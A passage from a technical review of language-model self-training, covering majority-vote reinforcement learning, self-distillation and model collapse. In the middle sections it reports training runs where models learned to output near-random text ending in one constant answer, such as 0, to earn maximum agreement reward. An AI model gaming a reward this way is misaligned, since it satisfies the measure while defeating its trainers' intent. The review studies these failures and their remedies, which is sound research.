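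If training on one question had no effect on the others, it could at best make the model always give its starting majority answer. A single answer from the trained model would then be right about as often as the original vote. If the trained model scores well above that vote, the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions, most likely because of what the model learned from other questions. Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark also improved results on the others. *RoiRL* (2025), which tests a variant that uses less compute, also reports gains on problems that the model had never trained on. For two of its three models, single answers after training were more accurate than the starting majority vote over ten answers.

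The model may not be learning new mathematics from those other questions. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on each level separately. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of the middle ones. It also wrote longest on the easiest, averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems and averaged 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is probably failing for some reason other than difficulty, such as writing past the answer or never finishing. On the hardest level, where such habits matter less, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

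That reading fits the idea of drawing out half-formed ability, but it also makes the size of the gain less impressive. Robert and Qader warn that even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models, though not those of Llama or OLMo models. This effect can't fully explain the gains, since Zuo and colleagues also raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found large gains only on tasks the model was already well suited to. The method can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score from 67.4% to 79.3%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.6% to 83.2%.

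Zuo and colleagues report that the method can work even when most of the majority answers used as labels are wrong, because many wrong answers differ from the label and so correctly receive no reward.

### Carrying context into the weights

A vote uses only the model's own answers. Self-distillation with privileged context gives the teacher extra information, so the teacher is, as Robert and Qader put it, "no stronger than the student, only better informed".

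In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use on-policy self-distillation to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce expert answers word for word. Shenfeld and colleagues instead show the expert answer to the teacher, a copy of the model whose weights are a moving average of the student's, and instruct it to respond in its own way.

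The method relies on a model being a good teacher when its prompt includes the expert answer. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on a test of choosing the right software tool and calling it correctly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded in 42% of cases alone and in 100% with the expert answer in its prompt. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. A smaller change should do less damage to the model's other abilities.

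There is another way to read the same procedure, as reinforcement learning with the reward

r = log p(answer | question, expert answer) − log p(answer | question)

An answer earns a positive reward if the model assigns it a higher probability after seeing the expert's version. Nobody has to write a scoring rule, but the quality of the reward depends on how well the model understands the expert's example.

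To test the learning of new facts, the researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Another language model wrote questions and answers about them. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
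|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Further pre-training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 |

The last row is close to a ceiling, since that model can look the facts up. Self-distillation nearly reached it without the facts in its prompt. The gap on indirect questions, where fine-tuning scored 80 and self-distillation 98, is more informative. It suggests that self-distillation taught the model facts it could use, while fine-tuning taught it particular answers.

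Self-distillation also did well at teaching skills. Shenfeld and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical questions whose answers included no reasoning. Standard fine-tuning cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by almost a third. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept responses close to their original length. On the skill tasks, the advantage over the original model persisted when each model had up to 128 attempts per question. Pure sharpening, which only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, would usually shrink that advantage because the original model would catch up with enough attempts.

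The researchers measured forgetting with six general benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, instruction-following and coding. Fine-tuning lowered scores substantially, and self-distillation was the only method to learn each new skill without a significant loss. They also trained one model on three skills in sequence. Under fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next began, but under self-distillation the model kept all three.

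Self-distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning, and it needs a model that can learn well from an example in its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation scored lower than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model. Student models also copied the teacher's phrasing, opening answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this, though other effects on reasoning from context that only the teacher sees are harder to spot.

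Hübotter and colleagues use feedback in place of expert answers. They mainly compare their method with GRPO, this time with rewards from real tests instead of votes. GRPO gives a whole program one score, and if every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing. The teacher can use feedback, such as a division-by-zero error on line 73, to identify which part of the program to change, even when the model has never solved the problem.

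They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 131 programming-contest problems. A random half of the tests for each problem supplied the feedback, and the full set supplied the final score. They also measured how much the model forgot, using benchmarks of instruction-following, writing and general knowledge:

| Method | Programming score | Average on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9 | 43.5 |
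| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| Self-distillation from feedback | 48.8 | 42.4 |

Self-distillation matched GRPO's final programming score with a quarter as many generated answers. It also caused less forgetting, losing 1.1 points on the other benchmarks against GRPO's 1.7. The final programming tests cover problems the model practised on, so they are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. In separate experiments on science questions and tool use, which held back test questions, self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

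The benefit comes partly from the feedback and partly from the detail of the signal. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the teacher's token-by-token corrections into one number per answer, the method still beat GRPO, but by a smaller margin. The student also surpassed its starting teacher. The starting teacher scored 42.5% with test output and one of the model's own successful programs in its prompt, and after 60 steps the student scored 48.3% without either.

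Both teams had to keep the teacher from following the student too closely. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the current student as the teacher, training diverged. A frozen teacher was stable but less effective than the moving average. Hübotter and colleagues got a best score of 49.3% with a moving average, 48.8% with a frozen teacher, and 36.1% with the current model as teacher, before that last run also diverged. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) offers a mathematical account of this, in which the expert answer keeps pulling the teacher back towards the desired behaviour while the averaging slows its drift.

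### What the successes draw on

A critic can accept these results but object that none comes from the model's predictions alone. Mobahi and colleagues' loop begins with true labels and assumes that the true function is smooth. The mixture needs labelled examples to set its weight. The other two methods use expert answers and test results. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher the article but not the answer, the share of fully correct responses fell from 89% to 75%, so the quality of the outside material matters a good deal. On this view, the successes support Nakamura and colleagues' claim that self-training works only when people build outside intelligence into it.

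Test-time reinforcement learning is the hardest case for a critic of self-made targets, because the model is never given a correct answer. It practices on a few hundred questions that people chose, with short answers that a program can compare. This practice does improve the model, but it doesn't protect any particular question from the confirmation effect. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases of this effect under the method and adds an outside tool to check answers before the vote.

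Defenders can reply that people rarely train a model on its own predictions alone. Programs have tests, documents have contents, and people who want a model to learn something usually have an example of it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, define their goal as reducing the work that people must keep doing during training, and they expect people to keep supplying goals, starting data, tools and environments. Self-made targets then help a model learn more from limited outside evidence, and the experiments with expert answers and feedback show that they can do this better than fine-tuning or a single reward.

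I think the reply succeeds against the claim that self-targets can't improve a model, but it concedes the critics' point about closed loops.

Yang and colleagues themselves warn that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. Researchers can measure how much a given method depends on such evidence. Robert and Qader recommend repeating the experiment outside the Qwen family and replacing the privileged context with empty or random text. If the model still improves as much with the replacement text, the privileged context wasn't the source of the gain.

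## When wrong majority answers mislead training and when they cancel out

Majority-vote rewards train a language model toward its own most frequent answer, which is often wrong. Critics who consider one question at a time conclude that training will make a wrong answer even more frequent. Defenders reply that each weight update combines many questions, so mistakes on different questions can cancel out.

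### One question on its own

Suppose a model draws so many answers to a question that its most likely answer, m, always wins the vote. The average majority-vote reward then equals p_m, the probability of m. Training that raises the average reward changes the logit of each answer i in proportion to

p_i (r_i − p_m)

where r_i is 1 for m and 0 for every other answer. For the winner this is p_m(1 − p_m), which is positive. For every other answer it is −p_i p_m, which is negative.

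If a wrong answer has probability 0.40, the correct one 0.35 and another wrong answer 0.25, the logits change in proportion to 0.24, −0.14 and −0.10. The correct answer becomes less likely even though it was nearly as common as the leading wrong one. In the majority-of-three calculation, which allowed only two answers, a wrong answer needed more than half the probability to displace the correct one, but with more possible answers it only has to be the most common.

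Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove a general version of this: under majority-vote training, the probability of the model's most likely answer goes to one, whether or not the answer is true. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the argument to rewards based on a model's confidence. They conclude that all such rewards sharpen the starting distribution, which helps if the model's confidence tracks correctness and does harm if it doesn't. (Yuxin Zuo, the lead author of TTRL, is on this team too, so the argument isn't only an outsider's objection.)

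The danger should be greatest on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* finds that the share of wrong majority answers on three mathematics benchmarks rises sharply with difficulty. A model's votes are therefore least reliable on the questions where it has the most to learn.

### Rising agreement and falling accuracy

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among its own answers, using three collections of mathematics problems. Each step used 16 problems with 32 answers to each. They compared the model with one trained on true answers, testing both on competition problems outside the training set. When the training problems were 12,000 from MATH or 919 from older AIME contests, majority voting matched the best scores of the runs with true answers. When they came from DAPO,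 a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers. It peaked at about double its starting level after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with true answers kept improving.

The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found almost random tokens followed by the same final answer for every problem. This strategy earns the maximum reward, since identical answers always agree. Training included only a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of weight λ, the optimum for a single question multiplies the winning answer's odds by e^(1/λ). Their λ was 0.001, which gives a factor of e^1000.

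In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learned to give the same wrong answer to unrelated science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on majority votes over 1,024 questions, and it improved before collapsing after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel turning against friction. Yet it gave 0 as the final answer to both problems and earned full reward for each. The model could evidently still solve them, but the reward depended only on the final answer, and the correct answer earned no more than 0 did.

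In the same experiments, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved under majority voting. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose.

The failure was milder on AIME 2024. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the test questions and tracked how many of its answers agreed with the majority. Agreement rose much faster with majority-vote labels than with true labels, and soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy improved from 7.5% to 22.1% but levelled off near step 125, once there was little disagreement left to learn from. With true labels, it reached 62.7%. That gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by voting, because both runs trained on the test questions but only the true-label run had the answers.

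### How errors on different questions can cancel

Some models end up more accurate after training than their majority vote was at the start, which the argument about a single question can't explain. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, even the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the update from a whole batch is the right thing to study. An update is a long list of changes to the weights, so it has a size and a direction, and it is the sum of contributions from all the questions in the batch. Let G_true be the update that true labels would give and G_vote the update from majority votes on the same answers. Wherever the majority is right, a question contributes the same to both. The difference comes entirely from questions with a wrong majority, and it splits into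 two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E

The shrinkage β is the fraction of the true-label update that is lost when voting replaces true labels. The misdirection E is the part of the voting update perpendicular to G_true. Shrinkage does little harm because it works like a smaller step size, but misdirection moves the model away from the direction of the true-label update.

Suppose a model trains on a batch of ten questions, and each correct label moves it one unit in a useful direction that all ten questions share. Four of the labels are wrong, and each of these moves the model one unit at right angles to that direction. The batch therefore moves the model six units in the useful direction instead of ten, or 40% less.

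If the four errors point in four unrelated directions, all at right angles to one another, their sum has length √4 = 2. The update is then about 18 degrees off course. If the four errors all point the same way, their sum has length 4 and the update is 34 degrees off. The difference grows with the batch:

| Questions, 40% with wrong labels | Useful movement | Errors in unrelated directions | Errors in one shared direction |
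|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 (18° off) | 4 (34° off) |
| 100 | 60 | 6.3 (6° off) | 40 (34° off) |
| 1,000 | 600 | 20 (2° off) | 400 (34° off) |

As a batch grows, unrelated errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the useful part of the update grows in proportion to it. Errors that push the model in a shared direction grow as fast as the useful part, so a larger batch doesn't reduce their relative effect.

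Wilson and colleagues prove the general result. Let R be the size of E divided by the size of G_true, B the number of questions and ε the share of them with a wrong majority. Then

R² = ε · (s_e²/s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here s_e is the typical size of one question's error, and s_g is the typical size of one question's true-label contribution. The coherence terms ρ_e and ρ_g measure how far the errors and the true-label contributions, respectively, point the same way across questions. If ρ_e is zero, R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. Some misdirection remains at any batch size if ρ_e is positive.

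### Measurements on five models

Experiments are needed to determine whether real voting errors cancel. Wilson and colleagues had five models answer each math problem 16 times and recorded a compressed gradient for every answer. This let them compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same answers.

They compared directions by the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Two true-label updates from different questions don't have a cosine of 1, because much of each question's contribution is specific to that question. So they split the questions into halves and computed three cosines across the halves: X between a voting update and a true-label update, Y between two true-label updates, and Z between two voting updates. The noise-corrected cosine is

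c = X / √(Y·Z)

This estimates how well the two kinds of update would line up with unlimited questions. It can come out slightly above 1 by chance.

| Model | True labels with true labels (Y) | Votes with true labels (X) | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
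| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

On every model, the voting update pointed in the true-label direction as far as the data could show. The errors on Qwen3-4B-Base were about as incoherent as updates from a purely random reward. The true-label contributions were 30 to 60 times more coherent than the errors. The coherence between true-label contributions from any two questions is still small, but it dominates the sum once a batch contains more than a few dozen questions.

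A wrong label also has little effect on its own question when batches are large. In the three models tested, with batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient supplied less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions supplied the rest. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and the voting update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. But in batches of eight, a question's own share was between 3% and 30%, so the single-question argument is stronger when batches are small.

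The most direct test compared two ways of corrupting true labels on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One reversed the rewards of randomly chosen answers. The other reversed the same share using one rule for every question, which picked the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. With 20% of rewards reversed, the noise-corrected cosine between the update and the true-label direction was 1.01 for random reversals and 0.29 for the length rule. At about 30%, random reversals still left the direction intact, but the length rule gave a cosine of −0.13, meaning the update pointed slightly away from the true-label direction.

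These reversals applied to individual answers, so a question with one bad reward usually kept many good ones. A false majority concentrates errors within a question. The test shows that the structure of errors can matter far more than their number, but not that a model can tolerate a wrong majority on 30% of questions.

Rahman and colleagues ran an experiment closer to that case, replacing a share of the true answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer from 96 attempts. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models on those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did worse once half the labels were wrong. On mathematics, the Llama model's training reward rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them.

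He and colleagues trained a model on 32 questions for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on other benchmarks. The improvement is hard to explain if each wrong label mainly affects its own question.

### Why matching updates did not give matching models

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once on majority votes and once on true labels, with the same 256 questions at each step. After 20 steps, voting had raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from true labels. But voting raised the accuracy of the majority over 64 answers only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true labels raised it to 84.5%. Voting mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more reliably.

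Of the hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these had a correct one after 20 steps of training on majority votes. That is nearly three times the rate at which majorities flipped when the researchers only drew fresh samples. The model never trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others.

The two runs drifted apart even though their updates matched at almost every point the researchers could measure. One likely reason is that small errors build up. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for true-label updates. The sum of the errors grew slightly faster than a random walk. Doubling the batch didn't close the gap, which also suggests that comparing single updates misses something.

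The main comparison also excluded questions whose 16 answers all had the same true reward, because they contribute nothing to the update under true labels. When all 16 answers are wrong, however, voting can still reward the most popular one. The exclusion left 164 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. With all 256 included, the noise-corrected cosine was still 0.985, but R, the relative size of the misdirection, rose from 0.43 to 0.75. A harder set of problems would probably contain more questions that the model always gets wrong, and so more voting updates where true labels would produce none.

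### From scattered errors to a shared one

The measurements are consistent with the collapses, because Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps and the collapses came after several hundred. They also report that the randomness of the model's output rose sharply after step 15 of the voting run, but they did not analyse this. Shafayat and colleagues saw almost random text after their model collapsed, though nobody has shown that this and the rise in randomness have the same cause.

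The constant answer is a clear case of an error that pushes the weights in the same direction on different questions. A change that makes 0 more likely on a chemistry question also makes it more likely on a physics question, and raises agreement on both. Early in training this error is rare, because 0 is unlikely to be the majority answer when the model seldom gives it. Wrong majority answers are then specific to their questions, and their effects mostly cancel. But once a stock answer becomes the majority on some questions, each further majority makes it more likely on the others. This account fits the sudden collapse after a long period of improvement, although Wilson and colleagues' measurements stop too early to confirm it.

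Training on small sets of questions fails in a different way. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its repeated answers to nearly every problem came to agree, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training then stops by itself, because unanimous answers produce no further updates. The model never needs to find one answer that works for every problem. But any wrong answer it consistently gives by then will stay, which would explain why accuracy levelled off in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

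The single-question argument therefore applies well to a question that the model sees repeatedly in a small batch, but poorly to the early stages of training on a large and varied collection. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where errors recur across many questions, as with common misconceptions. Their measurements all come from mathematics problems, where wrong answers tend to be specific to each problem, so results could be quite different in subjects where a model keeps making the same mistake.

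### Which remedies add independent information

The proposed remedies differ in which of two problems they address. The first is an underlying error that affects many of a model's answers. More votes won't correct it, so the correction has to come from outside the model. The second is that the model can earn reward by producing answers that match each other, and changing the reward may be enough to fix this.

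Outside tools can supply new evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a second language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. An answer that matches the program's output counts as several votes (five in the best setting), and every other answer counts as one. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on the easier MATH-500. The method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

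Some of that gain came just from having a second model check the work, since the checker raised the AIME score to 18.3% even without running any code. For a capable model, the benefit doesn't depend on another model's knowledge. When Qwen3-4B checked its own work during training, it reached 39.8%, almost the 40.0% it got with a separate checker and well above the 36.4% from voting alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 16.7% when it did its own checking.

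Because the checks were right only about 73% to 75% of the time, the method gives checked answers extra votes instead of discarding the rest. Discarding them worked less well. The programs also start from the model's own solution, so they can catch an arithmetic slip but may repeat a misreading of the problem. Logic puzzles allow a stricter check, because a solver can test an answer against the puzzle's rules. On these puzzles, a small model scored 52.1% before training, 48.6% after training on plain votes and 78.5% after training on checked votes.

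A few true labels can help researchers decide when to stop training, even if the labels aren't used in the reward. Shafayat and colleagues set aside about 170 problems, or 1% of DAPO, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. This kept nearly all of the gain on other benchmarks, because accuracy on those peaked at about the same step. But this method doesn't correct any wrong answers before then.

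Updating the model that produces the labels more slowly, or freezing it, adds no information. It can still prevent a collapse, because the model being trained no longer changes the labels by changing its answers. Shafayat and colleagues took all majority labels from the starting model and kept them fixed. Training became stable and reached about the same accuracy as with majority votes from the current model. With fixed labels, a model that always answers 0 gets no reward on a question unless the starting model's majority answer was 0.

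Labels frozen from the starting model can weaken the update, though. Late in their voting run, Wilson and colleagues compared these labels with labels from the current model. Accuracy was similar, at 33% for the frozen labels and 35% for the current ones, but the frozen labels delivered only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for the current ones. Most of that loss comes from the update being smaller, so frozen labels may simply make training slower and safer. A teacher that lags behind the student should fall between frozen and current labels. It delays the reward for a constant answer, but if the student keeps giving that answer, the teacher will eventually give it too.

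Other methods try to get a better signal from the model's own answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer a reworded version of each question and uses agreement across the two versions. On three Qwen models, plain majority labels became much less accurate during training, while the accuracy of Co-rewarding's labels stayed stable. Rewording can expose mistakes that depend on how a question is phrased, but not misconceptions that appear in both versions. For example, a model that answered 0 to everything would still give matching answers.

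Zhang and colleagues, who proved the result about single questions, rewarded answers that the intermediate steps of a solution consistently support. With this method, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for voting and 67.4% for GRPO with true labels. Yang and colleagues weighted votes by the model's confidence and made smaller updates on questions whose answers varied very little. Their best AIME 2024 score for Qwen2.5-7B was 23.5%, up from 22.1% with plain voting but still far below the 62.7% from true labels. On the easier AMC problems, their method added about five points.

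Another idea is to detect when correct answers are about to vanish from a model's samples. Detection has to come early, because once an answer is missing, neither a vote nor a tool that checks the sampled answers can reward it. An answer with a 2% probability is missing from a set of 64 samples about 27% of the time, and one with a 0.5% probability about 73% of the time. A program can easily detect that a minority answer is disappearing and slow the training down, but it can't determine whether that answer is correct without a true label or an outside check.

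## Whether collapse is inherent or comes from training choices

Majority voting sharpens a model's predictions by design. Plain self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers without a vote or a filter, has no built-in tendency to do so, because the average update is zero. Yet models trained this way often become repetitive or overconfident. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when training uses only synthetic data. Other researchers attribute collapse to how people sample, filter and fit that data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the outcome depends not only on recursion but also on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows. If that is right, engineers can prevent much of the damage by changing a few settings.

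### Five rounds on the same questions

Sumit and colleagues tested the idea with a deliberately simple loop. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 general-knowledge questions once each, in at most 32 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned it in two passes on those answers, right or wrong, and the updated model answered the same questions again. After five rounds, they compared the models on 600 separate multiple-choice questions, using three random seeds for the main runs.

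Accuracy barely changed, from 0.573 to 0.567, but the model's predictions became much more certain. Their entropy, averaged over the tokens of the model's own answers, fell from 0.293 in the first set of answers to 0.117 in the fifth.

Sumit and colleagues distinguish a model's temperature, meaning how confident it is overall, from its discrimination, meaning how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Engineers can correct temperature after training by dividing every logit by a constant, but this rescaling generally can't fix poor discrimination. The researchers measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

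The starting model's average confidence was 0.963, but it got only 57% of the questions right, so anything that made it less confident would have looked like an improvement. The researchers therefore calibrated it first, by choosing a constant that made its confidence match its accuracy, and kept that constant for all five rounds. By the end, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.049. AUROC went from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the noise. But the ranking got worse at the top. Accuracy on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident fell from 0.867 to 0.800, or about eight more mistakes in 120 questions.

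Most of the overall shift was easy to reverse. In each round, the researchers chose a new constant that returned the model's average entropy to that of the calibrated starting model. They did not need correct answers to choose it. For all but one of the training methods they tried, this constant calibrated the model almost as well as one fitted to the correct answers.

### Why the model became more certain

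The loop departed from the zero-update argument in two ways. One was that it sampled with top-p truncation, a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.95, a prediction of (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) becomes (0.63, 0.26, 0.11, 0), so training on the samples steadily lowers the last option's probability. If the top token already has a probability of at least 0.95, the sampler always picks it. This happened at 73% of steps with the starting model and 90% after five rounds. Truncation therefore removes more variety as the model concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and training on the truncated samples increases that concentration.

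The loop also trained on each answer twice. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.50 each, and one large training step on a sampled answer raises its probability to 0.62. A second step on the same answer raises it to 0.71. If the model drew a fresh answer for the second step, it would pick the other one 38% of the time, and training on that one would lower the first to 0.47. Neither procedure favors one answer on average, but repeating the same sample leaves the model more certain.

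Sumit and colleagues removed these departures separately and then together. The standard loop kept 79.5% of the model's output entropy per round. Without truncation it kept 85.6%, and with a single pass over the answers it kept 94.4%. Two passes over half of the answers take the same number of updates as a single pass over all of them but kept 88.1%, so less training explains only part of the gain from a single pass. With a single pass and no truncation, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first set of answers and 0.296 in the fifth.

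That last result comes from one seed. Although entropy stayed flat, the model still changed, ending up underconfident by 0.073 on the multiple-choice questions. The experiment supports the claim that sharpening is avoidable, but it used a small model, short answers and only five rounds.

### How a neutral process still loses variety

The zero average update seems to conflict with the finite-sampling calculation, in which a model that learns from samples of itself eventually keeps only one option. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives a formula that contains both results. Suppose a rare word makes up a share μ of a body of text, and a model fitted to that text replaces a fraction α of it with M freshly sampled tokens. The word's new share μ′ then has

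E[μ′] = μ,  Var(μ′) = α² μ(1 − μ)/M

A word's expected share of the text doesn't change, but its actual share moves at random. If the word starts at 1% and the model replaces all the text, its share typically changes by one percentage point with 100 tokens and by 0.01 percentage points with a million. The expected share is an average over many possible runs, and the word becomes more common in some and disappears from others. A developer has only one run, so a stable average offers little protection if the samples are small.

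The formula assumes that the next model adopts the frequencies in its sample. Sumit and colleagues drew one answer per question, so a model that did this would have lost all variety on those questions in a single round. But entropy stayed flat when the model made one pass over untruncated samples, because a light pass moves it only slightly towards each answer. Gilestro represents trained networks as random drift plus a bias. In those terms, truncation is a sharpening bias, while repeated passes make the model follow the random variation in its sample more closely.

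### A collapse that came from the random seed

Some rapid collapses may come from reusing the same random seed in every round of training. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) fine-tuned the language model StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own text continuations per round. After three rounds, the share of distinct four-word phrases had fallen from 0.98 to 0.15. When they changed one line of code to use a new random seed each round, the share ended at 0.95.

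The explanation lies in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. At each step it draws a random number x for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the largest ratio of probability to x. If an engineer sets one seed for a batch, every prompt in the batch gets the same random numbers. A token with probability p and draw x then wins in a share of prompts equal to

exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

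With p = 0.10 and a lucky draw of x = 0.01, the token wins 91% of the time instead of 10%. Training on the results raises the token's probability. If the next round reuses the seed, the token gets the same draw, and at p = 0.20 it wins 96% of the time.

Variety fell rapidly only when prompts shared a seed and that seed was reused across rounds. When each prompt had its own seed, variety survived even if those seeds were reused every round. Across seven models, three rounds with one shared, reused seed lowered the phrase measure to between 0.045 and 0.38, while independent seeds kept it at 0.98 or above.

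Even with independent seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly and three became incoherent, though their phrases remained varied. Liu and Han also truncated and filtered the samples and penalised repeated words, any of which may have contributed to these results. The zero-update argument doesn't apply to their setup, because each round trained a fresh copy of the original model on text from the latest model.

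### Remedies for overconfidence

Sumit and colleagues ran several proposed remedies through their loop:

| Training method | Entropy kept per round | Average confidence minus accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy on most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.795 | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| Single pass | 0.944 | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.833 | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
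| Entropy bonus | 0.858 | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Focal loss | 0.969 | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
| Two untruncated answers per question | 0.902 | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 |
| Half reference answers | 1.313 | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 |

An entropy bonus changes the loss to reward spread-out predictions. It kept the model close to calibrated, as did the single pass and truncated cross-entropy, but none of the three clearly improved AUROC. Focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, improved AUROC, and so did training on two different answers per question. However, both made the model underconfident. Replacing half of the model's answers with correct reference answers made it the most underconfident.

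Rescaling can fix a shift in temperature, so the researchers combined focal loss with their label-free correction. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.147 to 0.094, about the level of the standard loop. AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop with the same correction. The gains are modest and were measured over three seeds, and the experiment can't rule out that focal loss helped simply by making the model train less.

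*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces truncated cross-entropy, which ignores tokens the model already predicts with near certainty. The loss for a token is the usual −log p if the model's probability p for it is at most 0.9, and zero otherwise. The researchers tested it in a loop where each stage rewrote all the earlier text with the latest model and added a fixed amount of new human text. They counted a model as failed when its accuracy on questions about the oldest text dropped below 75%. Models trained with ordinary cross-entropy failed between the first and second rewriting, and truncated cross-entropy delayed failure by a factor of 2.3.

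The benchmark scores are less impressive. On Wikipedia text, a one-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 65.9% with ordinary training and 67.8% with the new loss before training on any synthetic text. After five synthetic stages, the scores were 59.4% and 61.1%. The new loss kept its small lead, but both scores fell by between six and seven points, so it delays one kind of forgetting but does not prevent the general decline.

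Using the model's own confidence to select its training data may make it overconfident. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of each round's answers, the model ended up overconfident by 0.046, while keeping a random half left it underconfident by 0.003. They ran this test with one seed and describe it as a warning. They also cite a proof that confidence filtering can prevent collapse, but in that setting the fixed starting model scores several candidate answers to each prompt. A filter that uses the current model trains it on the answers in which it was already most confident.

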